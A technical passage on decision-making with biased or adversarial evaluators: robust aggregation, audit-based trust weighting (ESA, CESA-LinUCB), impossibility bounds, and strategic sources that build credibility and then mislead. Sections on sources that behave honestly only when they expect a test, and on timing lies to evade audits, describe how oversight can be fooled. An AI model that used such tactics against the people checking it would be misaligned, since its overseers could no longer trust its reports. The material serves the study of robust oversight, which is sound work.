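| If B is better | 50% | 60% |

In fact A is better. A naive assistant assumes that the buyer always uses the better supplier, so it expects a pass rate of 80% if A is better and 60% if B is. Given enough results, it will settle on whichever rate fits them better, so it will choose B if the pass rate is below about 71%. The pass rate falls that low if the buyer orders from B more than 31% of the time. The assistant then becomes sure that B is better, even though every result it saw was real.

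An assistant that also estimates how the buyer chooses won't make this mistake. If the buyer uses each supplier half the time, 65% of the goods pass. If B were the better supplier, at most 60% would pass under any mix of the two, so A must be better. The assistant can learn this from a bad expert, but only because the buyer can't fake an inspection. If the buyer could type in any result, a pass rate of 65% would fit both rows of the table.

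Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this idea in simulations with 500 possible worlds and 20 actions. The expert took the best action half the time and otherwise acted at random. In worlds where an ideal expert's results would have been very informative, the learner that trusted the expert had high regret throughout, while the one that modelled the expert came to rely on its own experience instead. Both learners could also learn from their own results, and the model assumes that the expert's habits don't change.

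### Means, medians and Dawid–Skene

A learner that has only the reports must compare the sources with one another. Taking a plain average offers little protection because its breakdown point is zero, which means that a single reviewer can move it as far as they like if scores have no upper limit. Even when scores are limited, a minority of reviewers can change which supplier the assistant picks. If three of the ten reviewers each add 0.4 to B's score, B's average rises to 0.62, and the assistant picks the wrong supplier.

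The breakdown point of an estimator is the share of bad data needed to push its estimate arbitrarily far. The median's is one half, the highest possible for an estimator of this kind, but a smaller share can still move the median enough to change a decision. In this example, B's median score would stay at 0.5 without noise, because the seven honest reviewers determine it. If honest scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and three reviewers always give B the maximum score of 1, B's median rises to about 0.61 on average, just above A's 0.60. With four such reviewers, it rises to about 0.69.

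Once the biased reviewers are a majority, the median can be worse than the mean. In the original example, eight reviewers give B a score of 0.7 and two give it 0.5. The two honest scores lower the mean to 0.66, but the median is still 0.7. B's false lead is 0.10 by the median and 0.06 by the mean, so a learner that uses the median will settle on B sooner.

In Ghasemi and Crowley's simulation in *Learning When to Trust*, the median also did worse than the mean. Two of the ten evaluators were honest, and five gave every option a score near 1. The other three told the truth in half of the situations and inverted the true values in the rest. The paper describes this as an 80% adversarial majority that corrupts the mean and the median by construction, which is too strong. Evaluators who score everything near 1 don't favour any option. If an option's true value is $R$ and an inverted score is $1-R$,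 the average score is $0.5 + 0.5R$ where the three tell the truth and $0.8 - 0.1R$ where they lie. So the mean ranks the options correctly in half of the situations and backwards in the rest.

A method that Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 goes further than either, because it estimates how accurate each source is without ever seeing the truth. For questions with two possible answers, a simple version works like this:

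1. Take the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each reviewer's accuracy $q$ as the share of provisional answers they match.
3. Take a new vote on each question, giving each reviewer a weight of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

(The full method uses probabilities instead of firm answers and allows each reviewer a different error rate for each true answer.)

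This works well when reviewers err independently. Suppose two reviewers are right 90% of the time and eight are right 60% of the time. Over many questions, the two good reviewers stand out because they match the provisional answers more often. With correct estimates, each good reviewer has a weight of 2.2 and each of the others has 0.4, so the two good reviewers outvote the other eight when they agree with each other.

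Now suppose the eight weaker reviewers copy one another. Step 1 adopts their shared answer every time, and step 2 rates them as perfect. The good reviewers match the provisional answers only 58% of the time, so they look mediocre. The answers never change after that, and the assistant is right 60% of the time when it could have been right 90% of the time. If the eight agree on the wrong answer to every question, the good reviewers match only 10% of the provisional answers and get negative weights, so the method treats their answers as evidence for the opposite.

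The reports alone cannot correct this. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the same reports fit equally well when every presumed correct answer is reversed and every accuracy $q$ becomes $1-q$. Dawid and Skene's method arrives at the version in which the majority is usually right because it starts from that version.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in simulations with ten options, ten evaluators and 5,000 rounds, and varied the share of biased evaluators. They compared it with a learner that also occasionally checked evaluators against trusted facts.

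| Biased evaluators | Dawid–Skene | Learner with occasional checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Performs very well | Low regret |
| 40% | Starts to accumulate extra regret | Near-zero regret |
| 60% | Regret grows linearly | Remains robust |
| 80% | Linear regret, the same as plain averaging | Regret grows more slowly than linearly |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

With no biased evaluators, both learners did well, and the checks barely reduced the second learner's performance. The paper puts the tipping point at 50%, but the sweep had no setting between 40% and 60%. It also reports that with 100% bias, the learner with checks stops trusting any evaluator and falls back on a random policy. This conflicts with the printed algorithm, which rescales the trust weights to sum to 1 after every check, so they can't all fall to zero.

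### Two worlds with the same reports

No way of combining reports can solve this problem in general. Ghasemi and Crowley's *Learning When to Trust* states a theorem that if honest sources are in the minority in some situations, any learner that uses only reports can have latent regret that grows linearly. The theorem is correct, but the proof circulating in July 2026 doesn't establish it.

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, A is better, and the honest minority says so while the biased majority favours B. In the second, B is better, and both groups favour B. The proof requires the reports to be identical in both worlds, but they aren't, so a learner could tell the worlds apart by checking whether anyone disagrees.

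The fix is to keep the same split of opinions in both worlds and change which side is honest. In both worlds, two reviewers score A higher than B by $\Delta$ on average, two others score B higher than A by the same amount, and the remaining six give both suppliers the same average score.

| | World 1: A is better by $\Delta$ | World 2: B is better by $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers 1–2 favour A | Honest | Biased |
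| Reviewers 3–4 favour B | Biased | Honest |
| Reviewers 5–10 favour neither | Biased | Biased |

Each reviewer behaves in exactly the same way in both worlds, including the random noise in their scores. The assistant's choices can depend only on the reports, its own earlier choices and any random numbers it uses. All of these have the same distribution in both worlds, so in round $t$ it chooses A with the same probability $q_t$. Its expected loss in that round is $(1-q_t)\Delta$ in World 1 and $q_t\Delta$ in World 2, which always add up to $\Delta$. Over $n$ affected rounds, the two latent regrets $R_1$ and $R_2$ therefore add up to $\Delta n$, and the larger of them must be at least half of that:

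$$\max(R_1, R_2) \ge \frac{\Delta n}{2}.$$

Ghasemi and Crowley's bound is half as large because their calculation includes an extra factor of one half. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 affected orders, the assistant must lose at least 500 in one of the two worlds. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses exactly 500 in both, so this pair of worlds cannot be used to prove a higher bound.

The six neutral reviewers keep the number of honest reviewers the same in both worlds. If two reviewers favoured A and eight favoured B, the reports would still be identical in both worlds, but an assistant that knew exactly two reviewers were honest could side with the minority. The construction works for any honest share up to one half. Above one half it fails, because the honest groups in World 1 and World 2 would have to overlap, and a reviewer in both groups would need to give different scores in the two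 worlds.

The same argument applies if reviewers are biased only in some contexts. Suppose they are honest about domestic goods, and the table describes only how they score imports. If 5% of 10,000 orders are for imports, the assistant must lose at least 25 in one of the worlds. Inspecting every domestic delivery wouldn't help, since the two worlds are identical for domestic goods. The reviewers would build up excellent records, but the assistant couldn't tell whether those records applied to imports.

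Ghasemi and Crowley take the theorem to mean that audits are necessary. They are necessary if the learner wants protection against every possible bias, but otherwise an assumption about the sources can be enough. If the assistant knows that most of its reviewers are honest and that their errors are independent, it can learn from the majority. If it knows that every biased reviewer echoes its stated opinion, it can vary that opinion at random and see who follows. Varying its opinion doesn't work on the reviewers in the table, because none of them reacts to what the assistant says. A Bayesian assistant could start with a 70% belief that reviewers 1 and 2 are the honest ones and always order from A. Its expected loss would then be $0.3\Delta$ per order instead of $0.5\Delta$, but only if the 70% is accurate, and no number of reports can confirm that.

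### A short list instead of an answer

An honest minority can still narrow down the possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant, 2017) studies what a learner can recover when only a share $\alpha$ of its data, possibly well below half, is good and the rest can be anything. The learner cannot reliably find a single answer, for the reason the two worlds illustrate, but it can often produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

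Suppose there are 50 suppliers, and each of ten reviewers names one as the best. The assistant knows that at least two of the reviewers are honest and right, but not which ones. It keeps every supplier that at least two reviewers named. That leaves at most five, since each needs at least two of the ten votes, and the best supplier must be among them. The biased reviewers can put up to four wrong names on the list, but they can't remove the right one.

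In general, the list has at most $1/\alpha$ entries when the honest sources agree exactly. If their reports are noisy, the assistant has to group answers that are close rather than identical. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant show how to do this for problems with many dimensions, where bad data can be much harder to distinguish from good data. Their list's length is still proportional to $1/\alpha$, and its accuracy depends on how widely the good data are spread.

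With only two suppliers, the list is useless because it may contain both of them. The list helps when there are many possible answers and the learner can get a little trusted information from elsewhere. In the same paper, the learner has a large set of untrusted data and a small set of verified data, which it can use to choose from the list. The company with 50 possible suppliers would need to inspect the goods of only five.

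## Checking sources against occasional ground truth

A laboratory test shows the company how good a delivery was and which reviewers described it correctly. If the company can afford only a few tests, checking the reviewers may be the more valuable use, because they score every order and the laboratory doesn't. In February 2026, Ghasemi and Crowley proposed Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), a method that works this way.

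### Lowering the weight of sources that fail an audit

Each round of ESA has four steps:

1. The assistant chooses a supplier, using its current estimates plus a bonus for suppliers it has tried less often.
2. All $M$ reviewers score the goods.
3. With probability $p$, the company tests the goods. If the result is $z$ and reviewer $m$ gave a score of $y_m$, the assistant multiplies that reviewer's trust weight by $e^{-\eta|y_m - z|}$. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.
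4. The assistant takes the weighted average of the scores, $\sum_m w_m y_m$, and adds it to the supplier's running average.

This is multiplicative weights, updated only on audited rounds. Suppose that on a typical audit, the biased reviewers miss the result by $\gamma$ more than the honest ones do. Each audit then multiplies the ratio of biased to honest weight by about $e^{-\eta\gamma}$, so after $n$ audits

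$$\frac{W_{\text{biased}}}{W_{\text{honest}}} \approx \frac{M_{\text{biased}}}{M_{\text{honest}}}\, e^{-\eta\gamma n}.$$

The proof of this result applies the factor in every round, but the algorithm changes the weights only after an audit. After $t$ rounds there have been about $pt$ audits, so the ratio shrinks as $e^{-\eta\gamma pt}$. If the company tests one order in ten, the decay takes ten times as many rounds as the proof implies.

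In the example with true values of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, eight of the ten reviewers add 0.2 to B's score. The ratio of their total weight to that of the two honest reviewers starts at 4, and B's weighted score falls below A's once the ratio drops below 1. With $\eta = 0.5$ and no noise, each audited order from B multiplies the ratio by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. B's score therefore falls below A's after $\ln 4/0.1$, or about 14, audits. This takes about 140 orders from B at a 10% audit rate and 1,400 at a 1% rate.

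The assistant will take longer to change its choice, because the inflated scores from before those audits are still in B's running average. If the assistant has been ordering only from B, the average falls below 0.6 after about 28 audits. It could avoid this delay by storing the individual scores and recalculating the average with its latest weights.

Noise slows the process too. If every reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an honest reviewer misses the test result by 0.16 on average and a biased one by 0.23. The difference is only 0.07, so the process takes about 38 audits instead of 14. ESA also doesn't distinguish noise from bias. A reviewer who always scores B exactly 0.1 too high has a smaller average error than the honest but noisy reviewers, so ESA eventually shifts trust from them to this reviewer. That is a mistake, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove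 a constant bias. The assistant can separate the two by averaging the signed errors over many audits.

### Tests with an 80% biased majority

ESA was the learner with occasional checks in the earlier ten-option comparison with Dawid–Skene. Ghasemi and Crowley also tested ESA on a grid and a simulated robot, with eight of the ten evaluators biased and an audit in about one round in ten.

| Test | What the biased evaluators reported | Result |
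|---|---|---|
| A 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 20 points and lava that costs 50 | A worthless "candy" square was worth 10 points, and lava cost only 1 | Learners using the mean or median score went for the candy; ESA recovered the safe route |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward | The faster the robot moved, the lower the score | The ordinary learner stood still; ESA hopped about as well as a learner trained on the true reward |

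The grid test is easier than it looks because one audited step into the lava removes almost all the influence of an evaluator who lies about it. With $\eta = 0.5$, an evaluator who reports −1 when the audit gives −50 has its weight cut by a factor of $e^{24.5}$, or more than 40 billion. The audits covered only the lava, not the candy. ESA learned that the candy was worthless because the evaluators who lied about it also lied about the lava. An evaluator who was honest about the lava but lied about the candy would have kept its influence.

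The Hopper test has a different weakness. In the test's description, the audit checks whether the robot moved forward when it made an effort, but in the list of settings, the audit is the true reward. If the list is right, the learner saw the true reward about 5,000 times in 50,000 steps. A learner could have trained only on those observations and ignored the evaluators. The comparisons don't include such a learner, so they can't show how much of ESA's success came from working out whom to trust.

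### Bias hidden by inaccurate audits

A real test has errors of its own, and a source can hide a bias among them. Suppose the laboratory's readings miss the truth by $\sigma$ on average. A reviewer who reports the exact truth then misses the readings by $\sigma$. One whose reports miss the truth by $\delta$ on average must miss the readings by at least $\delta - \sigma$. To keep up with the honest reviewer, the biased one therefore needs $\delta - \sigma \le \sigma$, or

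$$\delta \le 2\sigma.$$

Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a source with so small a bias is effectively no longer an adversary. Whether they are right depends on how close the options are. If the laboratory is off by 0.1 on average, the bound allows a bias of 0.2, which is twice A's lead over B.

The bound describes the worst case. If the laboratory's errors are as likely to be high as low, and the reviewer can't foresee them, then any steady bias increases the reviewer's average miss, though a small bias increases it very little. Suppose A leads by only 0.02, eight reviewers add 0.03 to B's score, and the laboratory's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.1. The biased reviewers miss the readings by only 0.003 more than the honest ones, and the assistant needs about 480 audits of B's goods, or 4,800 orders at a 10% audit rate, before its weighted scores put A first. Each wrong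 order loses only 0.02, so the total loss is less than 100, but a company that cares about the ranking itself would have the wrong ranking for a long time.

### Trust that depends on the situation

ESA gives each reviewer a single weight, which doesn't suit someone who is honest about domestic goods and biased about imports. Ghasemi and Crowley address this with CESA-LinUCB, which they published in March 2026. It describes each order by a list of $d$ features, written $x$, such as its size, its urgency and whether it is an import. Reviewer $m$'s trust weight is a function of those features:

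$$\hat w_m(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_m \cdot x}}.$$

The numbers in $\theta_m$ measure how each feature affects the reviewer's reliability. If $\theta_m \cdot x$ is 2 for domestic goods and −2 for imports, the assistant gives this reviewer a weight of 0.88 on domestic orders and 0.12 on imports.

The assistant assumes that each supplier's value is also a weighted sum of the features. It finds the coefficients $\theta_a$ for supplier $a$ by minimising

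$$\sum_t \sum_m \hat w_m(x_t)\,(y_{t,m} - \theta_a \cdot x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta_a\rVert^2,$$

where the first sum covers the orders placed with that supplier. This is ordinary regression, except that a distrusted score counts for less. The last term keeps the coefficients small while there is little data. The assistant then orders from the supplier with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so the assistant can distrust everybody at once. Its uncertainty then stays high and it keeps exploring.

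With probability $p$, the company audits an order and learns whether the choice was good or bad. The assistant labels each reviewer according to whether their score roughly agreed with this verdict, and adjusts $\theta_m$ by one small step towards predicting the label. The trust functions don't change between audits. The assistant uses the verdict only to judge the reviewers and never adds it to its estimate of the supplier's value.

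### The regret bound

The paper gives a bound on latent regret of

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}} + d\sqrt{T} + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}T\right),$$

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors.

The first term is the cost of learning whom to trust. The VC dimension $d_{VC}$ measures how complicated the pattern of a source's bias can be: it is the largest number of situations that the trust rule could sort into "reliable" and "unreliable" in every possible way. For a rule that draws a straight boundary through $d$ features, it is $d+1$. After $t$ rounds the learner has had about $pt$ audits, and its trust rule is wrong in a share of situations of order $\sqrt{d_{VC}/(pt)}$. If each mistake costs at most 1, adding them up over $T$ rounds gives

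$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{\frac{d_{VC}}{pt}} \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{T\,d_{VC}}{p}}.$$

A learner with $d$ features would incur the second term, $d\sqrt T$, even if all its sources were honest. The third term comes from the definition of a reliable source, which allows a bias of up to $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$. The learner does not correct bias within this limit, so the loss continues for as long as it runs.

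With 20 features, a 5% audit rate and 5,000 rounds, the first two terms are each about 1,400, ignoring constants. The learner can lose at most 5,000, so the bound guarantees little over this many rounds. It becomes more useful over more rounds if $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is very small.

### Two problems with the theory

The proof counts the effect of a mistake only in the round where it happens, and assumes that the learner has only clean data in the other rounds. But the scores that the learner wrongly trusted stay in the regression and affect its estimates in every later round.

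*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows how much harm this can do. If the total corruption is $C$, existing bounds for ordinary regression include a term of order $dC\sqrt T$, so a single bad score can add far more regret than one bad round would. The paper also proves that a learner that is nearly optimal on clean data can have linear regret once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt T$. In the example with 5,000 rounds, $\sqrt T$ is about 71, while the trust rule may make around 1,400 mistakes.

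This doesn't show that CESA-LinUCB fails. Its mistakes become rarer as audits accumulate, and if they are spread evenly over kinds of order, the bad scores become a shrinking share of the data and the bound keeps its form. But the mistakes may be concentrated in situations the learner seldom meets, where there is little good data to offset them. A learner could guard against this by also using He and colleagues' uncertainty weighting. Treating the mistakes as corruption would then give a bound whose first term is about $d\sqrt{T d_{VC}/p}$. With 20 features and 5% audits, that bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds roughly 170,000.

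The paper also presents its bound as matching its result on how many audits a learner needs, but the two have different forms. Suppose the assistant must work out which of two groups of reviewers is honest, and the suppliers differ by $\Delta$. It needs about $1/\Delta^2$ audits of the disputed orders, which takes $1/(p\Delta^2)$ such orders, and it can lose $\Delta$ on each. The total is

$$\frac{1}{p\Delta^2} \times \Delta = \frac{1}{p\Delta}.$$

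With $p = 0.05$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this is 200, no matter how long the company keeps ordering. The first term of the upper bound grows with $\sqrt T$.

A lower bound of the right form exists for a simpler problem without features. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who can distort every score except those the learner audits. They prove that with $K$ options and $N$ audits, any learner loses an amount of order $T\sqrt{K/N}$ in the worst case. If the learner audits a share $p$ of the $T$ rounds, then $N = pT$ and this becomes $\sqrt{KT/p}$. In the worst case, the gap between the options is smaller for longer runs, so the audits never quite establish which option is better. This result makes the dependence on $T$ and $p$ in CESA-LinUCB's bound plausible, but it doesn't confirm the dependence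 on $d_{VC}$.

### Two honest evaluators out of ten

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB with 20 features, five actions and the ten evaluators described earlier, of whom two were honest, three inverted the truth in half of the situations and five praised everything.

CESA-LinUCB's total regret levelled off at about 100, while a learner using the median score passed 1,900. The honest evaluators ended up with 60% to 80% of the trust. A version that explored by Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, reached a total regret of about 750.

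The researchers also varied the audit rate. Below 1%, the learner often failed. Its regret fell steeply as the rate rose to 5%, and hardly changed between 5% and 100%. The researchers call this a phase transition and suggest that checking one interaction in twenty may be enough in practice. But the learner needs a certain number of audits to fit its trust functions, and a 5% rate that gives 250 audits in 5,000 rounds would give only 25 in 500. Regret may also have levelled off because the learner uses audits only to judge its sources, so more audits help little once it has judged the sources correctly.

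The paper lists a comparison with a learner that uses only the audits but doesn't report the result, which is the most important one missing. There is good reason to expect CESA-LinUCB to win, because each audit tests all ten evaluators but only one of the five actions. With 250 audits, the audit-only learner would have 2.5 audits for each of its 100 coefficients (20 per action), while CESA-LinUCB gets 12.5 labels for each of an evaluator's 20 coefficients. The audit-only learner might do better with fewer features or with more evaluators who are honest only in complicated patterns.

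The test also provides little evidence about flattery. The paper calls the five evaluators who praise everything sycophants, but they don't favour any action, and no evaluator in the test responded to what the learner expected. The model can't represent such a source either, because it treats each source's bias as a fixed function of the situation and the action. Adding the assistant's current leaning to the model's list of features might let it learn that a reviewer is unreliable whenever the assistant already favours B.

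Good-or-bad verdicts also make flatterers hard to catch. As the assistant improves, more of its audited choices turn out to be good, and a reviewer who praises everything agrees with every good verdict. Once most choices are good, most of this reviewer's labels will be "reliable", which violates the paper's assumption that the labels are right more often than not. In the reported test, trust in the constant praisers stayed at about 0.15, so the problem didn't appear there. A numerical test result would avoid the problem, because a reviewer who scores a 0.6 product at 1.0 is visibly wrong even when 0.6 is the best available.

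### How many audits a learner needs

If the gaps between the options are fixed, the learner can stop auditing fairly soon. Rangi and colleagues describe a simple strategy that verifies every choice until it is almost certain which option is best, and then picks that option for good. The number of audits is of order

$$\sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a^2}.$$

For two suppliers with a gap of 0.1, that is about 920 audits for 10,000 orders and 1,380 for a million, ignoring constants. No attack can hurt this learner, because it never uses an unverified report. They also prove that for any learner to keep its regret logarithmic under attack, its number of audits must grow with $\ln T$.

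This strategy makes reviewers unnecessary, and it suits a company that repeatedly places the same kind of order with the same few suppliers. It works poorly for a company with thousands of products, which would have to test each one hundreds of times, while a reviewer's reliability may carry over from one product to the next.

If audits and mistakes both cost money, the company can choose the number of audits that minimizes the total cost. Suppose an audit costs as much as a loss of 1 in value. Adding the number of audits to the bound of $T\sqrt{K/N}$ gives a total of order at least $T^{2/3}$, and the best number of audits grows at the same rate. The best audit rate therefore falls as the task gets longer, even in the worst case. For example, $T^{2/3}$ is 464 for 10,000 orders, or 4.6% of them, and 10,000 for a million orders, or 1%.

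A learner can also use audits to limit its losses from sources with a corruption budget $C$. Rangi and colleagues add $B$ audits to the BARBAR algorithm and show that the loss from corruption is of order $\min(C, T/\sqrt B)$ for a fixed number of options. The audits cap a loss that would otherwise keep growing with $C$, and four times as many audits halve the cap. This result assumes that the attacker chooses the distortion before seeing the learner's choice, but a reviewer who scores goods after they arrive has already seen it. For such a source, the paper sketches a similar guarantee that requires the learner to know $C$ in advance.

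Occasional checks also give a stronger guarantee when losses vary little from round to round. In *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, Mitra and Gopalan (2019) study a learner that follows one of $K$ experts and may look up the true losses in only $n$ of $T$ rounds. They prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{QT\ln K/n}$, where $Q$ measures this variation. With 100 checks in 10,000 rounds, and ignoring the logarithm, the bound is 1,000 if $Q$ is as large as $T$ but 100 if $Q$ is only 100. They assume that nobody adjusts the losses in response to the learner's choices, so the result does not cover sycophantic sources.

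### Subtracting the bias

ESA and CESA-LinUCB both respond to a biased source by relying on it less, which wastes information if the bias is stable. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) instead measure the bias and remove it. Their sources are predictive models. Each time the learner tries an option, it receives both the true reward and a prediction. It also has a pool of predictions for cases it never tried.

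For the company, the cases with true rewards are the audited orders. Suppose it has tested 50 orders from B, with an average result of 0.50. The reviewers gave those orders an average of 0.70, and gave another 950 untested orders an average of 0.68. The assistant's estimate of B's value is

$$0.50 - \lambda\,(0.70 - 0.68),$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how closely the reviewers' scores follow the test results. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the estimate is 0.484. The reviewers' scores suggest that the tested batch was slightly better than usual, so the assistant adjusts for that. Their inflation of about 0.2 is in both averages and cancels out.

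With $n$ tested and $N$ untested orders, and a correlation of $\rho$ between scores and results, this method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

$$1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the factor is 0.39, and the 50 tests are as informative as 128 would be without the reviewers. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the bias. A reviewer who always inverts the truth has a correlation of −1 and is as useful as a perfect one, whereas a trust weight would discard those reports. A reviewer who gives every order the same score has no correlation, so the assistant ignores that reviewer and loses nothing.

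Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards and predictions follow a joint normal distribution, their regret bound is never worse than the best possible without predictions. Their method also consistently outperformed the standard one in case studies on choosing language models and recommending videos. But the method requires tested and untested reports to come from the same distribution. A reviewer who scores honestly when expecting a test and inflates the other scores would defeat it, because the bias would no longer cancel.

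### A few judgments of one's own

Sometimes the company has no laboratory, but its manager can look at a few products in person. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that these few checks can be enough to find the best products, even when most raters are adversarial and collude.

Suppose 100 raters each score some of a large number of products, and at least 20 of the raters are reliable. The reliable ones roughly agree about which products are best, so they form a group of at least 20 with similar opinions. There can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager rates some randomly chosen products and follows the group that agrees best with those ratings. If the reliable group matches the manager on 90% of products and the others match on 50%, 20 products will nearly always be enough to identify it. A bad group is more likely to be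 chosen if it lies about only a few products, but then following it does less damage.

The groups are hard to find because two raters may never have scored the same product. The algorithm treats the scores as a table with most entries missing. It fills in a list of top products for each rater, while limiting how many substantially different lists the table can contain. It also makes every list the same length, so that a spammer who praised half of all products doesn't have more influence than an honest rater who praised the best tenth. The algorithm then uses the manager's ratings to pick out the most accurate lists and combines them.

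Let $\alpha$ be the share of reliable raters and $\beta$ the share of products the manager wants to select. To get within $\epsilon$ of the best possible average quality with 99% probability, the manager must rate a number of products of order

$$\frac{\ln\left(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\right)}{\beta\epsilon^2},$$

and each rater must score a number of order $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$. When there are as many raters as products, neither number depends on how many products there are. If half the raters are reliable and the manager wants the better half of the products to within 0.2, these come to about 150 and 10,000, leaving out constants. If only a fifth are reliable and the manager wants the top tenth to within 0.1, they are about 6,200 and 12.5 million. The manager's share of the work is close to the minimum possible. The raters' share is absurdly large in the second case, though Steinhardt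 and colleagues say that their bound on it can probably be improved.

The reliable raters don't have to use the same scale as the manager. A harsh rater counts as reliable if they give clearly higher scores to products the manager thinks are much better. However, the reliable raters' errors must be independent, so the guarantee would not hold if they shared a misconception.

Later work develops the use of a few verified reports to choose from a short list, which *Learning from Untrusted Data* calls semi-verified learning. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner can find the threshold separating two classes when most crowd workers are adversarial, provided the others are right more often than wrong on every example. The number of verified points can be much smaller than the number of quantities to estimate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*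 (2025), though, even the best entry on the lists from earlier methods was inaccurate, and checking can't produce an answer better than that entry. The most accurate way to combine verified and unverified data was still an open question.

### What makes an audit useful

All of these methods need audits that the sources can't predict. If the reviewers know that the laboratory tests only the first delivery of each quarter, they can score that delivery honestly and inflate the rest, and ESA will leave every weight unchanged. The company should collect the scores first, then randomly choose which orders to test. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the manager likewise rates products after all the raters have reported, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

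The company also has to test where a bias would change its decision. If 5% of 10,000 orders are imports and it tests 1% of all orders at random, it will test only about five imports. With the same 100 tests, it could check 20% of the imports. Learners can make such choices as they go. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) let a forecaster vary its chance of looking up each outcome. This forecaster looked up far fewer outcomes than one that looked up all of them, and did only slightly worse.

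Testing only when trusted reviewers disagree misses any error they all share. If the testing rule is fixed, strategic sources can also work out when they won't be tested. Running some random tests in every kind of situation reduces both risks. If the company tests some kinds of order more than others, then when it adds up a reviewer's errors, it should divide each one by the probability that the order was tested. Otherwise the heavily tested kinds will count too much in the reviewer's record.

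ESA and CESA-LinUCB test only the option that the learner chose, so they can miss lies about options it didn't choose. Suppose the eight biased reviewers are honest about B but take 0.2 off A's score. A's average is then 0.44 and B's is 0.50, so the assistant orders from B. Every test of B's goods shows that all ten reviewers were accurate about B, and the lie about A goes undetected until the assistant tries A and happens to test the delivery. The company can find it sooner by paying for samples from A.

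Testing the chosen option also does little to expose a flatterer who names the assistant's favourite, because this flatterer is right exactly as often as the assistant. If the assistant chooses correctly 90% of the time, only one test in ten can distinguish the flatterer from an expert, so the company learns most by testing the choices it is least sure about.

Finally, the audit must not share the sources' bias. Random audit errors slow ESA down, but even with very noisy audits, regret in its ten-option test still grew more slowly than linearly. A systematic error is much worse. If the laboratory also overrates B by 0.2, the eight biased reviewers match its readings perfectly and the two honest ones miss by 0.2 every time. The honest reviewers start with 20% of the trust and lose nearly all of it, so the assistant would have been better off without the tests. The same can happen when the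 "ground truth" is the learner's own rule or judgment. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model, a learner with a small bias comes to trust the sources that share it.

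## Sources that earn trust and then spend it

An audit measures a source's past accuracy, but the learner needs to predict its future accuracy. A strategic source that understands the learner's rule can report accurately until the learner relies on it, and then mislead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a learner who must judge an adviser's unknown motives only by what the adviser does. In this model, even an enemy has a reason to be accurate and useful for a while, because it can use the credibility later.

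Suppose an enemy reviewer gains $x$ from lying about an order of size $x$. The company finds out when the goods arrive and never listens to that reviewer again. Order sizes are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. On the last order the reviewer has nothing to lose and always lies, which gains 50 on average. With one order still to come, a lie therefore pays only if the present order is larger than 50. If $V_n$ is the value of waiting when $n$ orders are still to come, then

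$$V_{n+1} = 50 + \frac{V_n^2}{200}.$$

The reviewer lies only about orders larger than $V_n$, which is 62.5 with two orders to come, 86 with ten and 98 with a hundred. Sobel's theory offers a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and this example shows why. When many orders are still to come, even an enemy tells the truth about nearly every order, but lies about one of the largest.

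A learner who understood this would give the reviewer no credit for telling the truth about an order of size 20 with ten orders still to come, since an enemy would have done the same. A true report on an order of size 95 would be strong evidence that the reviewer is a friend. (An enemy who expected this reasoning would behave differently, so the example isn't a full equilibrium.) Rules that count correct reports treat the two reports the same. The Beta-distribution learner from the first section, starting from mild trust, would rate the reviewer 99.9% reliable after 1,000 accurate reports on small orders.

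### A thousand accurate rounds

Multiplicative weights has the same weakness. Suppose the assistant has two reviewers, X and Y, and learns the truth after each round. For 1,000 rounds, X has no loss and Y has a loss of 0.1 per round. Then X starts misleading the assistant every round, for a loss of 1 each time, while Y's loss stays at 0.1.

The weights depend only on total losses. After $s$ misleading rounds, X has a total loss of $s$ and Y has $100 + 0.1s$. The two totals are equal when $s = 100/0.9$, so X keeps the larger weight for about 111 rounds of constant lying, whatever the learning rate. Checking only a tenth of the rounds doesn't change this on average, because X then earns and loses trust ten times more slowly.

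| Strategy over 2,000 rounds | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Follow X throughout | 1,000 |
| Follow Y throughout | 200 |
| Multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.5$ | About 202 |
| Follow X for 1,000 rounds, then Y | 100 |

The assistant's regret against the best fixed reviewer is about 2, which is very good by the usual standard, even though it let X, a known liar, direct its orders for 111 rounds. Regret stayed low because X's lies added about 100 more to the assistant's loss than following Y would have, and the assistant had avoided the same amount of loss by following X earlier.

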